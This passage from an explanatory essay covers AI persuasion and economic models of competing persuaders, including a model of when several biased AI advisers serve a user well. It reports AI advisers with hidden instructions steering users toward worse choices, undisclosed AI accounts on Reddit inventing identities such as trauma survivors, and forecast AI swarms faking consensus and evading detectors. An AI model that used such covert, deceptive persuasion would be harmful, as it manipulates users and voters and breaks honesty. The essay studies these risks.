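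Covert influence can be much stronger when someone asks an AI for help with a decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional problems. Each problem had four options, one clearly best. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial cases and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial cases, 87% of participants whose adviser had only the hidden instruction still called the adviser helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser also used established influence tactics.

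This result probably differs from Kalla's because someone choosing a fitness tracker has no settled opinion to defend and is already giving the adviser her full attention. The voter who asks a chatbot what the bus measure would do may be more like this shopper than like the people in Kalla's study.

### How fake accounts could imitate public agreement

Fake accounts can get around the limit on attention because they can influence people who never talk to them. A voter who scrolls past twenty posts in favour of the bus network may conclude that most of her neighbours support it.

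*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator might do this with AI. A "swarm" in the paper is a group of AI agents that run many fake accounts, coordinate with one another and adapt to the people they interact with, whereas older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated a single script.

They identify five capabilities. A single operator could direct thousands of personas and change their message at once, while each persona adapts to its surroundings. The agents could map social connections and enter communities with appeals that fit local beliefs. They could write and behave enough like different people to escape detectors, which look for accounts that act suspiciously alike. They could test many versions of a message, measure the reactions and spread the most effective ones. They could also stay in a community for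 months or years and gradually shift its discussions.

They see false consensus as the most immediate danger, since people often take the apparent views of their peers as evidence. Suppose the voter starts at 50%, and any one resident's opinion on whether the buses will shorten commutes is right 60% of the time. She sees eight posts that say they will and two that say they won't. If ten residents wrote them independently, each favourable post multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. The odds become 1.5⁶, about 11 to 1, so she should be 92% confident. If one operator wrote all eight favourable posts and would have written them whatever the facts, they are no evidence, and the two remaining posts should lower her confidence to 31%.

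Schroeder and colleagues also argue that swarms could flood the web with text that later language models learn from. A swarm's operator would then reach voters through the chatbots they already use, even if they never saw the original posts.

Much of this is a forecast. The best-known precedent, the Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency around the 2016 US election, had little success. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame the campaign's reliance on human labour, its blunt messages and its slow adaptation, all of which AI could improve on. But cheap writing does not by itself bring an audience, and a swarm needs measurable feedback to improve, which it gets very little of if nobody reads its posts.

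### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the closest thing to a public test of such accounts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts did not disclose that they were AI. In an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers explained that they wanted evidence from a real online setting because experts had warned that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion.

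*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method and analyses the 1,532 comments that became public. For each post, the system wrote sixteen possible replies. A language model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic. For others, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from earlier posts. Others came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum.

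Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and according to public reports, the accounts received between 6 and 12 deltas each. So the accounts did persuade people outside a paid survey. But they didn't have to win people's attention first, because the forum's users ask for counter-arguments and read the replies. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they could persuade strangers who are scrolling past.

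Jaidka and Ahmed coded the comments for persuasive tactics:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the other person | 93% |
| Citing outside sources such as research or laws | 75% |
| Conceding a point or partly agreeing | 73% |
| Claiming authority from personal experience | 65% |
| Referring to the other person's identity or background | 46% |
| Using vivid, easily remembered cases in place of representative evidence | 44% |
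| Claiming an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma | 43% |

Compared with human commenters on the forum, the accounts appealed to authority more often, were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on experience. The invented experiences are the clearest case of deception, since a language model has never worked as a counsellor or survived an assault. Many of the other tactics are harder to judge, because honest debaters also cite research and make concessions. The analysis counts tactics but doesn't test which ones persuaded anyone. The public data also don't show which model wrote each comment.

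The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. Users and moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the accounts used made-up identities, and that the researchers had profiled people from their posting histories. The researchers had also instructed at least some agents to ignore ethical considerations. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team's preprint is no longer public.

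The objections create a lasting problem for research, because a covert test on people who have not consented is the most realistic way to measure covert persuasion and also the hardest to justify. Kalla's design is a partial alternative, since his participants had at least agreed to use a chatbot for a study.

### Influence operations and elections, 2024 to 2026

Operators of real campaigns have used AI since at least 2024, mostly with poor results. Schroeder and colleagues report that AI-generated deepfakes circulated during that year's election campaigns in Taiwan and India. OpenAI began to publish reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their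 own posts because nobody else was replying, an attempt at false consensus that reached almost no audience.

Foreign operations had similar trouble before the US midterms of November 2026. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) collects several investigations. The social network analysis firm Graphika found three groups of China-linked accounts on X that drew attention mostly from their own circles. The threat intelligence firm Alethea reported on Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian state-backed operation. In early October it used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts, with more than 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. An OpenAI report in October described an Iran-linked campaign that had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, mostly about US-Iran relations, not the elections.

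These cases and the Reddit experiment provide partial examples of the steps that Schroeder and colleagues describe:

| Step | Closest documented case | Difference from a full swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct many personas at once | Doppelgänger's fake and automated accounts | The automated accounts boosted posts; there is no sign that AI agents coordinated themselves |
| Enter a community with tailored appeals | The Reddit accounts | They joined one forum where people ask for arguments |
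| Pass as different people | The Reddit accounts' invented identities | About 30 accounts, not thousands |
| Test and improve messages continuously | Sixteen drafts for each Reddit reply | A model chose the winner before anyone had reacted |
| Stay active for a long time | Doppelgänger and the Iran-linked campaign | Neither shows agents building up trust inside a community |

No case in the table combines all five steps, and none documents a false consensus that changed public opinion.

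Domestic campaigns spent far more. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, backed by over $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of the advertisements. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won, and Democrats won nationally by a landslide. Researchers and campaign strategists told reporters that many of the advertisements altered real images or showed scenes too absurd to believe, so voters may have seen them as manipulative.

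### Are the effects missing or hidden?

Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, we should see the results by now. He points to the failed foreign operations, the 1.7% reply rate for Parsi's texts, and the midterm polls. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising, so if it had changed minds, they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

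He attributes this to the very easy conditions in experiments, where participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their beliefs strongly, and trust the AI by default. Kalla's experiment supports the point about attention, but it can't test the point about weak beliefs because everyone in it was also a volunteer.

The polling argument is weaker than it looks because very little of the midterm campaign tested conversational AI. The advertisements were videos made with AI, whereas the experiments with large effects involved conversations. An absurd video's failure to persuade is little evidence about an agent that answers a voter's objections. The same reasoning could also wrongly credit AI persuasion for the Democrats' unexpected strength, because the firm that sent 3 million AI texts worked for them. At the rate in the bus example, 35,000 conversations would have won over only about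 5,000 people, before any fading.

Tadepalli also says he sees no sign that bot accounts on social media persuade anyone. This is a poor test of covert persuasion, because he would mistake the most successful bots for people. Threat reports have a similar bias because they only describe operations that somebody caught. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may have been stopped quietly, while others could come to light much later. Saifuddin Ahmed, who worked with Jaidka on the Reddit analysis, added that researchers depend on social media companies for data, and that disinformation in private messaging apps is far harder to track.

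An operation that reaches millions of people on a public platform is hard to keep secret, because it also reaches journalists, researchers and the other side's supporters, who have reason to expose it. A large public swarm is therefore unlikely to have been changing many votes unnoticed. A chatbot, by contrast, can talk privately to millions of people without any of them seeing what it tells the others. Audits like the one at Princeton can detect whether its answers favor one side, but not whether they changed anyone's vote.

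Effects of a plausible size would also be hard to detect, even with good data. Researchers would need about 40,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point in an evenly divided vote, and about 4 million in each to detect a shift of a tenth of a point. They could use fewer if participants' earlier opinions made the estimate more precise. A four-point polling error would hide either effect.

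The election results therefore count against the idea that AI persuaders already move national votes by several points, but they can't rule out shifts of a fraction of a point, which could decide a close race or a local ballot measure. Ahmed worries more about harm that vote totals would not reveal. His research on deepfakes in several countries suggests that once people know how common fakes are, they can dismiss real evidence as made up, and he expects this to slowly erode trust in institutions.

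## When rivalry forces persuaders to reveal the truth: the basic theory

Most of the experiments so far exposed people to one persuader at a time. Campaigns, courts and markets usually have several, and people often hope that each will expose what the others try to hide. Economists have worked out when this hope is justified, using models that start with a single persuader and then add rivals.

### A prosecutor who chooses the evidence

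Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a persuader can influence someone who knows what the persuader wants and updates her beliefs without error. In their model, the persuader and the target share a prior belief about which of several states the world is in. The persuader chooses a signal, a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state. The target sees the rule and the message, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the action that is best for her. The persuader has commitment, meaning it chooses the rule before it knows the state and cannot alter or suppress the message afterwards.

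Their main example is a trial. A judge believes there is a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty. She considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, but by assumption she convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result.

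If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with a less accurate investigation, which reports all the guilty defendants as guilty, along with 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent, so the investigation reports 600 as guilty, 300 of whom are innocent. The judge knows all this, so a guilty report raises her belief that the defendant is guilty to exactly 0.5, which is enough for her to convict. The prosecutor therefore wins 60% of his cases.

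He can't do any better, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to her prior. Here, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so an average of 0.3 allows convictions in at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging requirement is the only limit, so for any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior, there is a signal that produces it.

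This gives a general method for finding the best signal, which is to plot the persuader's payoff against the target's belief, then draw the lowest curve that lies on or above the plot and never bends upwards. This curve is called the concave closure, and its height at the prior is the most the persuader can get. In the trial, the prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. The concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

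The investigation does not make the judge right more often. She is right about all 300 guilty defendants and 400 of the innocent ones, or 70% of cases, but she would also have been right 70% of the time by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor told no lies and the judge made no errors in reasoning, so his advantage came entirely from choosing what she could learn.

### Adding a defence attorney

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who wants an acquittal and can also commission any investigation at no cost. Alone, the defence would investigate nothing, because the judge already acquits by default. When both attorneys choose their investigations, the only equilibrium is full disclosure.

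| Who investigates | Convictions per 1,000 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or the defence alone | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| The prosecutor alone | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Both | 300 | 0 | 0 |

To see why, suppose the combined evidence sometimes leaves the judge with a belief *μ* that is neither 0 nor 1.

If *μ* is below 0.5, she acquits. The prosecutor could order a conclusive test only in these cases. It would prove guilt with probability *μ*, so he would win some cases that he now loses.

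If *μ* is 0.5 or more, she convicts. The defence could order the same test, which would prove innocence with probability 1 − *μ*, so it would win some cases it now loses.

So whenever any doubt remains, one of the attorneys gains by revealing more. Once the judge knows the truth in every case, neither attorney can gain, because neither can take back what the other has revealed. Full disclosure is therefore the only equilibrium.

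The prosecutor's preferred investigation leaves the judge with a 0.5 probability of guilt in 600 of 1,000 cases, and the judge convicts in all 600. If the defence orders a conclusive test in those cases, the 300 innocent defendants go free and the conviction rate falls from 60% to 30%, even though the prosecutor would have preferred to keep the judge in doubt.

People follow this reasoning only partly. In a laboratory game, *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) found that adding a second sender increased both the information revealed and the receiver's payoff, but the senders stopped short of full disclosure.

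### Does more competition always mean more information?

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no persuader would want to give the target further information at any belief she might end up with. They also show that increasing competition cannot make the equilibrium outcomes as a whole less informative, whether by stopping persuaders from colluding, adding more persuaders, or making their interests less aligned.

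In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, any game with at least two persuaders has an equilibrium with full disclosure, even if every persuader would prefer secrecy. A persuader who expects another to reveal everything can't prevent it, and so has no reason to hold back. Gentzkow and Kamenica find this prediction unappealing and suggest that it may make more sense to look at the least informative equilibrium.

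More competition can still leave the target worse off if it changes which facts she learns. In one of their examples, two persuaders with identical interests want the target to know an important fact but not a trivial one. If both have already revealed the trivial fact, neither gains by adding the important one, so the target learns only the trivial fact. A single persuader would have told her the important one.

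The results also depend on what each persuader can reveal. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that, in general, competition can make persuaders reveal more or less. It also identifies a condition under which competing persuaders always reveal no less than colluding ones, whatever their interests. The condition is that, whatever the others reveal, each persuader can bring about on its own any possible outcome that is more informative. In the trial, the defence must be able to test exactly those defendants whom the prosecutor's evidence leaves in doubt. If only the police have access to the DNA samples, the defence can't do this, and the conviction rate may stay at 60%.

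### When facts can be verified

An older theory assumes that persuaders can hide facts but can't fake them, and it doesn't assume commitment. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that whether competition then brings out all the relevant information depends on how sophisticated and well informed the target is.

Suppose a study found that the bus network would save commuters some whole number of minutes between 0 and 10. The Yes campaign has the study, and can publish it or keep quiet. A sceptical voter knows that the campaign has the study and wants her to expect a large saving. If the study found 10 minutes, the campaign would publish it. Silence therefore means 9 minutes or less, but then a campaign with a finding of 9 would also publish, so that she doesn't assume a smaller saving. The same argument applies to 8, 7 and so on, until silence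 can only mean 0. She learns the truth from a single persuader, so competition is unnecessary.

A trusting voter draws no conclusion from silence. If she expects 5 minutes by default, the Yes campaign will publish only findings above 5. When the study finds 2 minutes, she hears nothing and still believes 5. But if the No campaign also has the study, it will publish any finding below 5. One campaign or the other then has a reason to publish every finding except 5, which she already believes. She reaches the right answer without having to understand either campaign's motives.

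Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can protect an unsophisticated target mainly when the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Rivalry can then reduce or eliminate her need for prior knowledge and scepticism. In other settings, they find that competition may not help her unless she is also sceptical.

The bus voter would be in a good position if both campaigns had the study and she could check what they told her about it, but either condition can fail.

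### Hidden selection and uncheckable claims

Commitment looks like the least realistic assumption, since few persuaders bind themselves to report bad news. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a weaker assumption gives the same result. The persuader may hide its findings as long as the target knows which investigation it ran and can verify whatever it does say, because the target will treat silence as bad news. Kamenica and Gentzkow also give real examples that come close to commitment. US law requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept only clinical trials that researchers registered in advance.

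A campaign's AI agent usually has no such constraint. If it shows a voter only the best of five studies, she may not know that the others exist, and so may not draw any conclusion from their omission. An opponent can solve this problem if it knows about the other four and can show them to her. If it can't get them, competition won't reveal them.

The situation is worse when nobody can check the claims. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because a persuader can say anything without penalty. Suppose both attorneys know whether the defendant is guilty but can only make assertions. Given how the judge responds to each pair of statements, the prosecutor picks his statement to make a conviction as likely as possible, and the defence picks its own to make one as unlikely as possible. Each attorney has the same goal and the same available statements whether the defendant is guilty or innocent,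 so they play the same game in both cases. In a game between exact opponents, each side's expected result is the same in every equilibrium. The conviction rate is therefore the same for guilty and innocent defendants, and the judge may as well ignore both attorneys and acquit everyone.

The two lying bus campaigns in the earlier example were in the same position. Persuaders with opposed interests bring out the truth when they have evidence, but their rivalry doesn't help when they only have assertions. Because people are so poor at spotting an AI's false claims, many claims that people could check in principle may still work like cheap talk.

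### Secrets that both sides want to keep

Rivals can share some interests. Gentzkow and Kamenica change the trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the judge has to decide whether the CIA obtained his confession legally or through torture. She convicts if she thinks it was probably legal, and her prior probability that it was legal is 0.3. The attorneys still want opposite verdicts, but neither wants terrorist organisations to learn how the CIA interrogates people, since those organisations could use the information to train their members.

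The number *c* measures how much the attorneys care about this shared interest compared with the verdict. If *c* is below 4, full disclosure is still the only equilibrium. If *c* is between 4 and 25, an outcome is an equilibrium whenever all the judge's possible beliefs are either at most 1/2 − 1/√*c* or at least 1/2 + 1/√*c*. With *c* = 16, these limits are 0.25 and 0.75. In the least informative equilibrium, the judge's belief is then 0.25 in 90% of cases and 0.75 in the other 10%. She gets a quarter of her verdicts wrong, and neither attorney will tell her more. If *c* is above 25, neither attorney wants to reveal anything.

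Competition still helps in the middle range, because every equilibrium is more informative than what either attorney would reveal alone. But it helps only to the extent that the attorneys disagree. Gentzkow and Kamenica find the same pattern in a model of two firms that advertise the quality of their products. The firms fully reveal whether one product is better than the other, but may leave the customer unsure whether both are good or both are bad. If the same bus manufacturer gave money to both campaigns, neither campaign would have much reason to mention that the manufacturer's buses break down. AI advisers with different biases may also have some biases in common, so consulting several does not guarantee that they will reveal every relevant fact.

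Even exactly opposed interests do not always force persuaders to reveal everything. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that two such persuaders disclose everything in every equilibrium if and only if their payoffs are nonlinear in the target's belief. The trial meets this condition because the verdict flips at a belief of 0.5.

For a case that doesn't meet this condition, suppose the Yes share of the vote always equals the voters' average belief that the buses will help, and each campaign cares only about its share. Voters start at 50%, and a new study would move them to 80% or 20% with equal probability. The expected Yes vote is 50% with or without the study, so neither campaign gains from commissioning it, and neither will if it costs anything. A campaign that cares about winning a majority can gain from a study. If voters start at 40%, the Yes campaign is losing, and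 a study that might move them above 50% gives it a chance.

### Evidence that is costly or divided

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that investigations are free. If they cost even a little, disclosure can stop before the judge learns the whole truth. Suppose the judge is 98% sure of guilt. The best test the defence could order would win an acquittal in at most 4% of such cases, so the defence has no reason to order it if it costs more than 4% of what an acquittal is worth to them. Each attorney would also rather let the other pay for evidence that helps them both.

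Persuaders may also know different things. In Au and Kawai's *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each persuader can reveal information only about the quality of its own proposal, and the target picks one proposal. Each persuader reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but disclosure is full only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. Two rivals therefore protect the target much less when each can speak only about itself than when they can investigate each other.

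*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies persuaders who each observe a different part of the truth. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under certain conditions on the prior, which cover cases where the persuaders' incentives are sufficiently aligned. This reverses the pattern in the trial, where opposed interests produced disclosure because either attorney could investigate the whole case and expose the other. Here, if only one persuader observes a fact, the others can't expose them for misreporting it.

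Teja and colleagues also offer a remedy, in which the target commits to a rule for how she will act on the reports before the persuaders choose what to report. For any prior, she can find a rule that makes full disclosure an equilibrium and gives her her highest possible payoff. A defensive agent might apply such a rule for a voter, but the campaigns would have to know the rule and believe that the agent would stick to it.

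### Can persuaders find the equilibrium?

An equilibrium predicts behaviour only if the parties can find it. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how hard it is to find one when several persuaders know the state and send their messages independently. They found one easy case, in which the target has a single best action in every state and the persuaders have enough different messages available. There is then an equilibrium in which the messages reveal the best action to her. With four persuaders and eight possible actions, each persuader needs only two messages. Any three of them can then send 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, enough to identify the best action even if the fourth deviates.

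This equilibrium is good for the target but often bad for the persuaders, who would like to find something better. Hossain and colleagues prove that finding a persuader's best response to its rivals, or even a close approximation, is NP-hard with as few as two persuaders, so no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because the target's belief depends on which messages the rivals send, and the persuader has to design one signal that works well across all the possible beliefs.

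If the target is indifferent between actions in some states, finding even one equilibrium can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in general two-player games. These results apply to the worst cases. Many small problems, including the trial, are easy to solve by hand.

Hossain and colleagues then trained neural networks to look for local equilibria, where no persuader can gain by changing its signal slightly. They tested the networks on 1,250 randomly generated games with two or four persuaders. The local equilibria the networks found typically left all the persuaders better off than full disclosure would.

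This matters for AI persuaders because developers often improve them through many small adjustments. The persuaders might settle at a point where none gains from a small step towards honesty, even though one could gain from a large step. The rivalry would look strategically stable while the target remained less than fully informed. However, the persuaders in the random games did not have exactly opposed interests, and the researchers measured how well the persuaders did, not how much the target learned.

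### Limited attention

The proof of full disclosure works because neither attorney can undo what the other reveals. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that this holds only if the target can process everything without effort. Otherwise, a persuader could drown out its rival's information by sending many useless messages.

Suppose the No campaign has one document that would change the voter's mind, and she has time to read five documents chosen at random. If there are 20 documents, she has a 25% chance of reading the important one. If the Yes campaign adds 80 irrelevant ones, her chance drops to 5%. The Yes campaign has said nothing false and hidden nothing, but it has removed most of the effect of its opponent's disclosure. An AI agent can write 80 documents in minutes, which makes this tactic much easier.

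Limited attention also means that persuaders have to compete to be heard. *Attraction versus Persuasion* (Au and Whitmeyer, 2018) models firms that advertise how much customers will learn from a visit, when visiting takes effort. A firm that promises more information attracts more visitors but has less control over what they conclude. The firms provide full information only if competition is fierce enough or customers expect high enough quality. Otherwise they randomize how much they reveal. Two campaigns may be too few for competition to be that fierce.

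### Mistakes in updating

The theory assumes that the target updates her beliefs correctly, but the proof for the trial only requires a judge who convicts on conclusive evidence of guilt and acquits on conclusive evidence of innocence. The proof still holds if she misreads all weaker evidence, because whichever attorney her mistake hurts can order the conclusive test. This is one reason opposed interests can protect even a target who reasons badly.

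Many political questions have no conclusive test, though. For example, nobody can prove in advance how a bus network will change commuting times. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can still cover such questions if "the state" is defined as what the best available evidence shows. Under full disclosure, the voter then sees all of this evidence, but she still has to interpret it.

Suppose there are five independent studies, and both campaigns reveal all of them. As in the earlier example, a study is favourable 80% of the time if the buses help and 40% of the time if they don't. A favourable study therefore doubles the odds that the buses help, while an unfavourable one divides the odds by three. Three favourable studies and two unfavourable ones multiply the odds by 8/9, so a voter who started at 50% should end up at 47%. A voter who only counts the studies will see three against two and conclude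 that the buses probably help.

The No campaign has no further evidence to reveal. It can only explain why an unfavourable study should count for more, and the Yes campaign will tell her the explanation is a trick. If she can't follow the argument, she may believe whichever agent sounds more convincing.

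## When a choice of biased AI advisers protects the user

The bus campaigns want a particular vote whatever the facts are, but many AI advisers have mixed aims. For example, the company behind a medical chatbot may want patients to recover but also want doctors to prescribe a sponsor's drugs. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked when a person who can consult several biased advisers does as well as she would with one adviser that fully shared her aims. They found that the answer depends more on whether the advisers' biases point in different directions than on how biased each adviser is.

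### The convex-hull condition

In their model, a user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on a state of the world that she doesn't know. Her utility *u*(*a*, *y*) measures, from 0 to 1, how good action *a* is for her in state *y*. Each of *k* advisers has its own utility *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*), which also depends only on her action and the state, so an adviser gains nothing from being consulted unless its advice affects what she does. The advisers all have the same information, and the user may have some of her own.

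As in Bayesian persuasion, each company first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its adviser replies at every point in every possible conversation. The user knows these rules, decides how to question the advisers, updates her beliefs correctly and then acts.

The convex-hull condition requires that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's own. Formally, there must be weights *w*₁, ..., *w*ₖ that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

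|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + ... + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*.

The number *ε* is the largest error in the approximation. The convex hull is the set of all such weighted averages. No single adviser has to be close to the user, and she doesn't need to know the weights. Adding an adviser can't make the condition harder to meet, because the new adviser can have a weight of zero.

### Two drug companies

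Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with a doctor whose AI advisers each favour one manufacturer's drugs. As an example with invented numbers, suppose she is choosing between drugs A and B. Her utility *u* is 0.7 if she prescribes the better drug for her patient and 0.4 if she prescribes the other. The bias *b* is +0.2 for drug A and −0.2 for drug B. Company A's adviser values *u* + *b*, and company B's values *u* − *b*.

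| Better drug | Prescription | Doctor (*u*) | Adviser A (*u* + *b*) | Adviser B (*u* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A | B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each adviser prefers its own company's drug even when the other drug is better. But the average of the two advisers' utilities equals *u* in every row, so the condition holds with *ε* = 0.

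Suppose drug A is better for 60% of patients, and neither adviser tells the doctor anything about individual patients. She prescribes A to everyone. If she knew which drug was better for each patient, she would switch 40% of them to B. Her average utility would rise by 0.12 and adviser B's by 0.28, while adviser A's would fall by 0.04. Adviser B therefore has a reason to tell her.

The same reasoning works from any starting point. Let *G* be the change in the average of *u* if the doctor learns everything, and *H* the change in the average of *b*. Adviser A gains *G* + *H* by telling her everything, and adviser B gains *G* − *H*. These gains add up to 2*G*, so if the doctor would benefit, at least one adviser would too. Therefore, an outcome in which she still lacks useful information is never an equilibrium.

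The biases don't have to be equally strong. If adviser A values *u* + *b* and adviser B values *u* − *b*/2, weights of one third and two thirds still give *u*. But the advisers do have to care somewhat about the user's interests. If one values only *b* and the other only −*b*, as with the bus campaigns and the attorneys in Gentzkow and Kamenica's trial, no weighted average gives *u*. Competition still made the attorneys reveal everything, so it can work without the convex-hull condition when the advisers are pure opponents who can both investigate the whole case.

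### A bias that all advisers share

If both advisers instead value *u* + *b*, every weighted average is also *u* + *b*, and adding a third adviser with the same bias doesn't change that.

A shared interest in engagement could have this effect. Suppose a user asks two chatbots whether to work through a personal problem with a chatbot or see a human therapist. Both companies earn more if she chooses the chatbot. With the numbers from the drug example, the chatbot is the better choice for 60% of users, and each company slightly prefers that the rest choose it too (0.6 against 0.5). If neither chatbot gives useful advice, everyone chooses the chatbot, which is the best possible outcome for both companies. Neither company can gain by giving useful advice instead, so this is an equilibrium, and 40% of users make the wrong choice.

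Full disclosure by both advisers is also an equilibrium, as in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, but both companies prefer to stay silent. Adding one adviser with the opposite bias, perhaps from an association of therapists, would make the condition hold again, no matter how many other advisers shared the original bias.

### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three results, all of which assume the convex-hull condition. Each one applies to every equilibrium between the companies.

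| What the user does | What else has to hold | Her guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the advisers and takes the best action given what she learns | A fully aligned adviser could lead her to her best action | At most 2*ε* below what that adviser would give her |
| Consults all of them, reports her beliefs honestly and chooses with some error | Her information and the advisers' information overlap | At most 2*ε* below full information, less an allowance for errors in her estimates and choices |
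| Tries out all of them, then uses only the best one | Nothing | At most 2*ε* below what a fully aligned adviser would give her |

When the user can learn her best action, the proof extends the argument about the two drug companies. Suppose one company switches to the conversation rule of a fully aligned adviser. The user then learns her best action and takes it. This change is the same whichever company switches, so the weighted sum of the companies' gains from it is close to the user's gain. The guarantee loses 2*ε* because the weighted average can be off from her utility by *ε* before the change and by another *ε* after it.

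This argument can fail if the user learns only part of the truth. Her decision may then depend on how the new information combines with what the other advisers say. She could decide differently if company A switched than if company B made the same switch, so the companies' gains no longer add up to hers.

The second result assumes that the user chooses with some error. A user who always takes the best-looking option can change her decision completely because of a tiny change in her beliefs. If she values two options at 0.70 and 0.68, she always takes the first, but if the estimates swap, she always takes the second. Under quantal response, the probability of each option is instead proportional to *e* raised to the power of *λ* times its estimated value. With *λ* = 20, she takes the first option 60% of the time, and 40% if the estimates swap. Similar beliefs then lead to similar behaviour,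 so it matters little which company gave her the information. With two options, her errors lower the expected value of her choice by at most ln(2)/20, or about 0.035.

She also needs accurate estimates. In each round of the conversation, she reports how good she now expects each action to be. An honest adviser would do the same, and the two would eventually agree. Their shared estimate is accurate if their pieces of information are substitutes, meaning that her own facts help her less once she knows the adviser's. Two rough estimates of the same commuting time are substitutes, but her bus number and a timetable are not, because each is of little use without the other.

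The guarantee is very weak for conversations of realistic length. With two options, the formulas require about 120 trillion rounds to ensure a 95% chance that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the right values. Real conversations may reach that accuracy far sooner, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

**A user who picks one adviser after a trial.** The user, or perhaps her employer, works out how well she would do with each adviser, then uses only the best one. In equilibrium, this adviser serves her at least as well as a fully aligned one would. If it served her worse, any company could win her over by offering a fully aligned adviser. The outcome would be the same whichever company did so, because she would ignore the others. At least one company would gain from the switch, so the original situation could not have been an equilibrium. This result needs no assumption about how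 much she can learn, but it is a weaker guarantee, because even a fully aligned adviser would leave her partly uninformed if conversations were too short to convey everything.

In all three cases, the companies have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with another version of the trial, in which two thirds of defendants are guilty and both attorneys care somewhat about a correct verdict. Combined, the attorneys' aims match the judge's exactly. But if each attorney plans as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge convicts everyone by default. The defence reveals just enough to get all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, the same as without any advice. So asking several chatbots the same question is not enough if their developers never took each other into account.

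### Tests with moral judgements, films and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues also tested whether weighted averages of AI models come closer to a person's preferences than any single model does. They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

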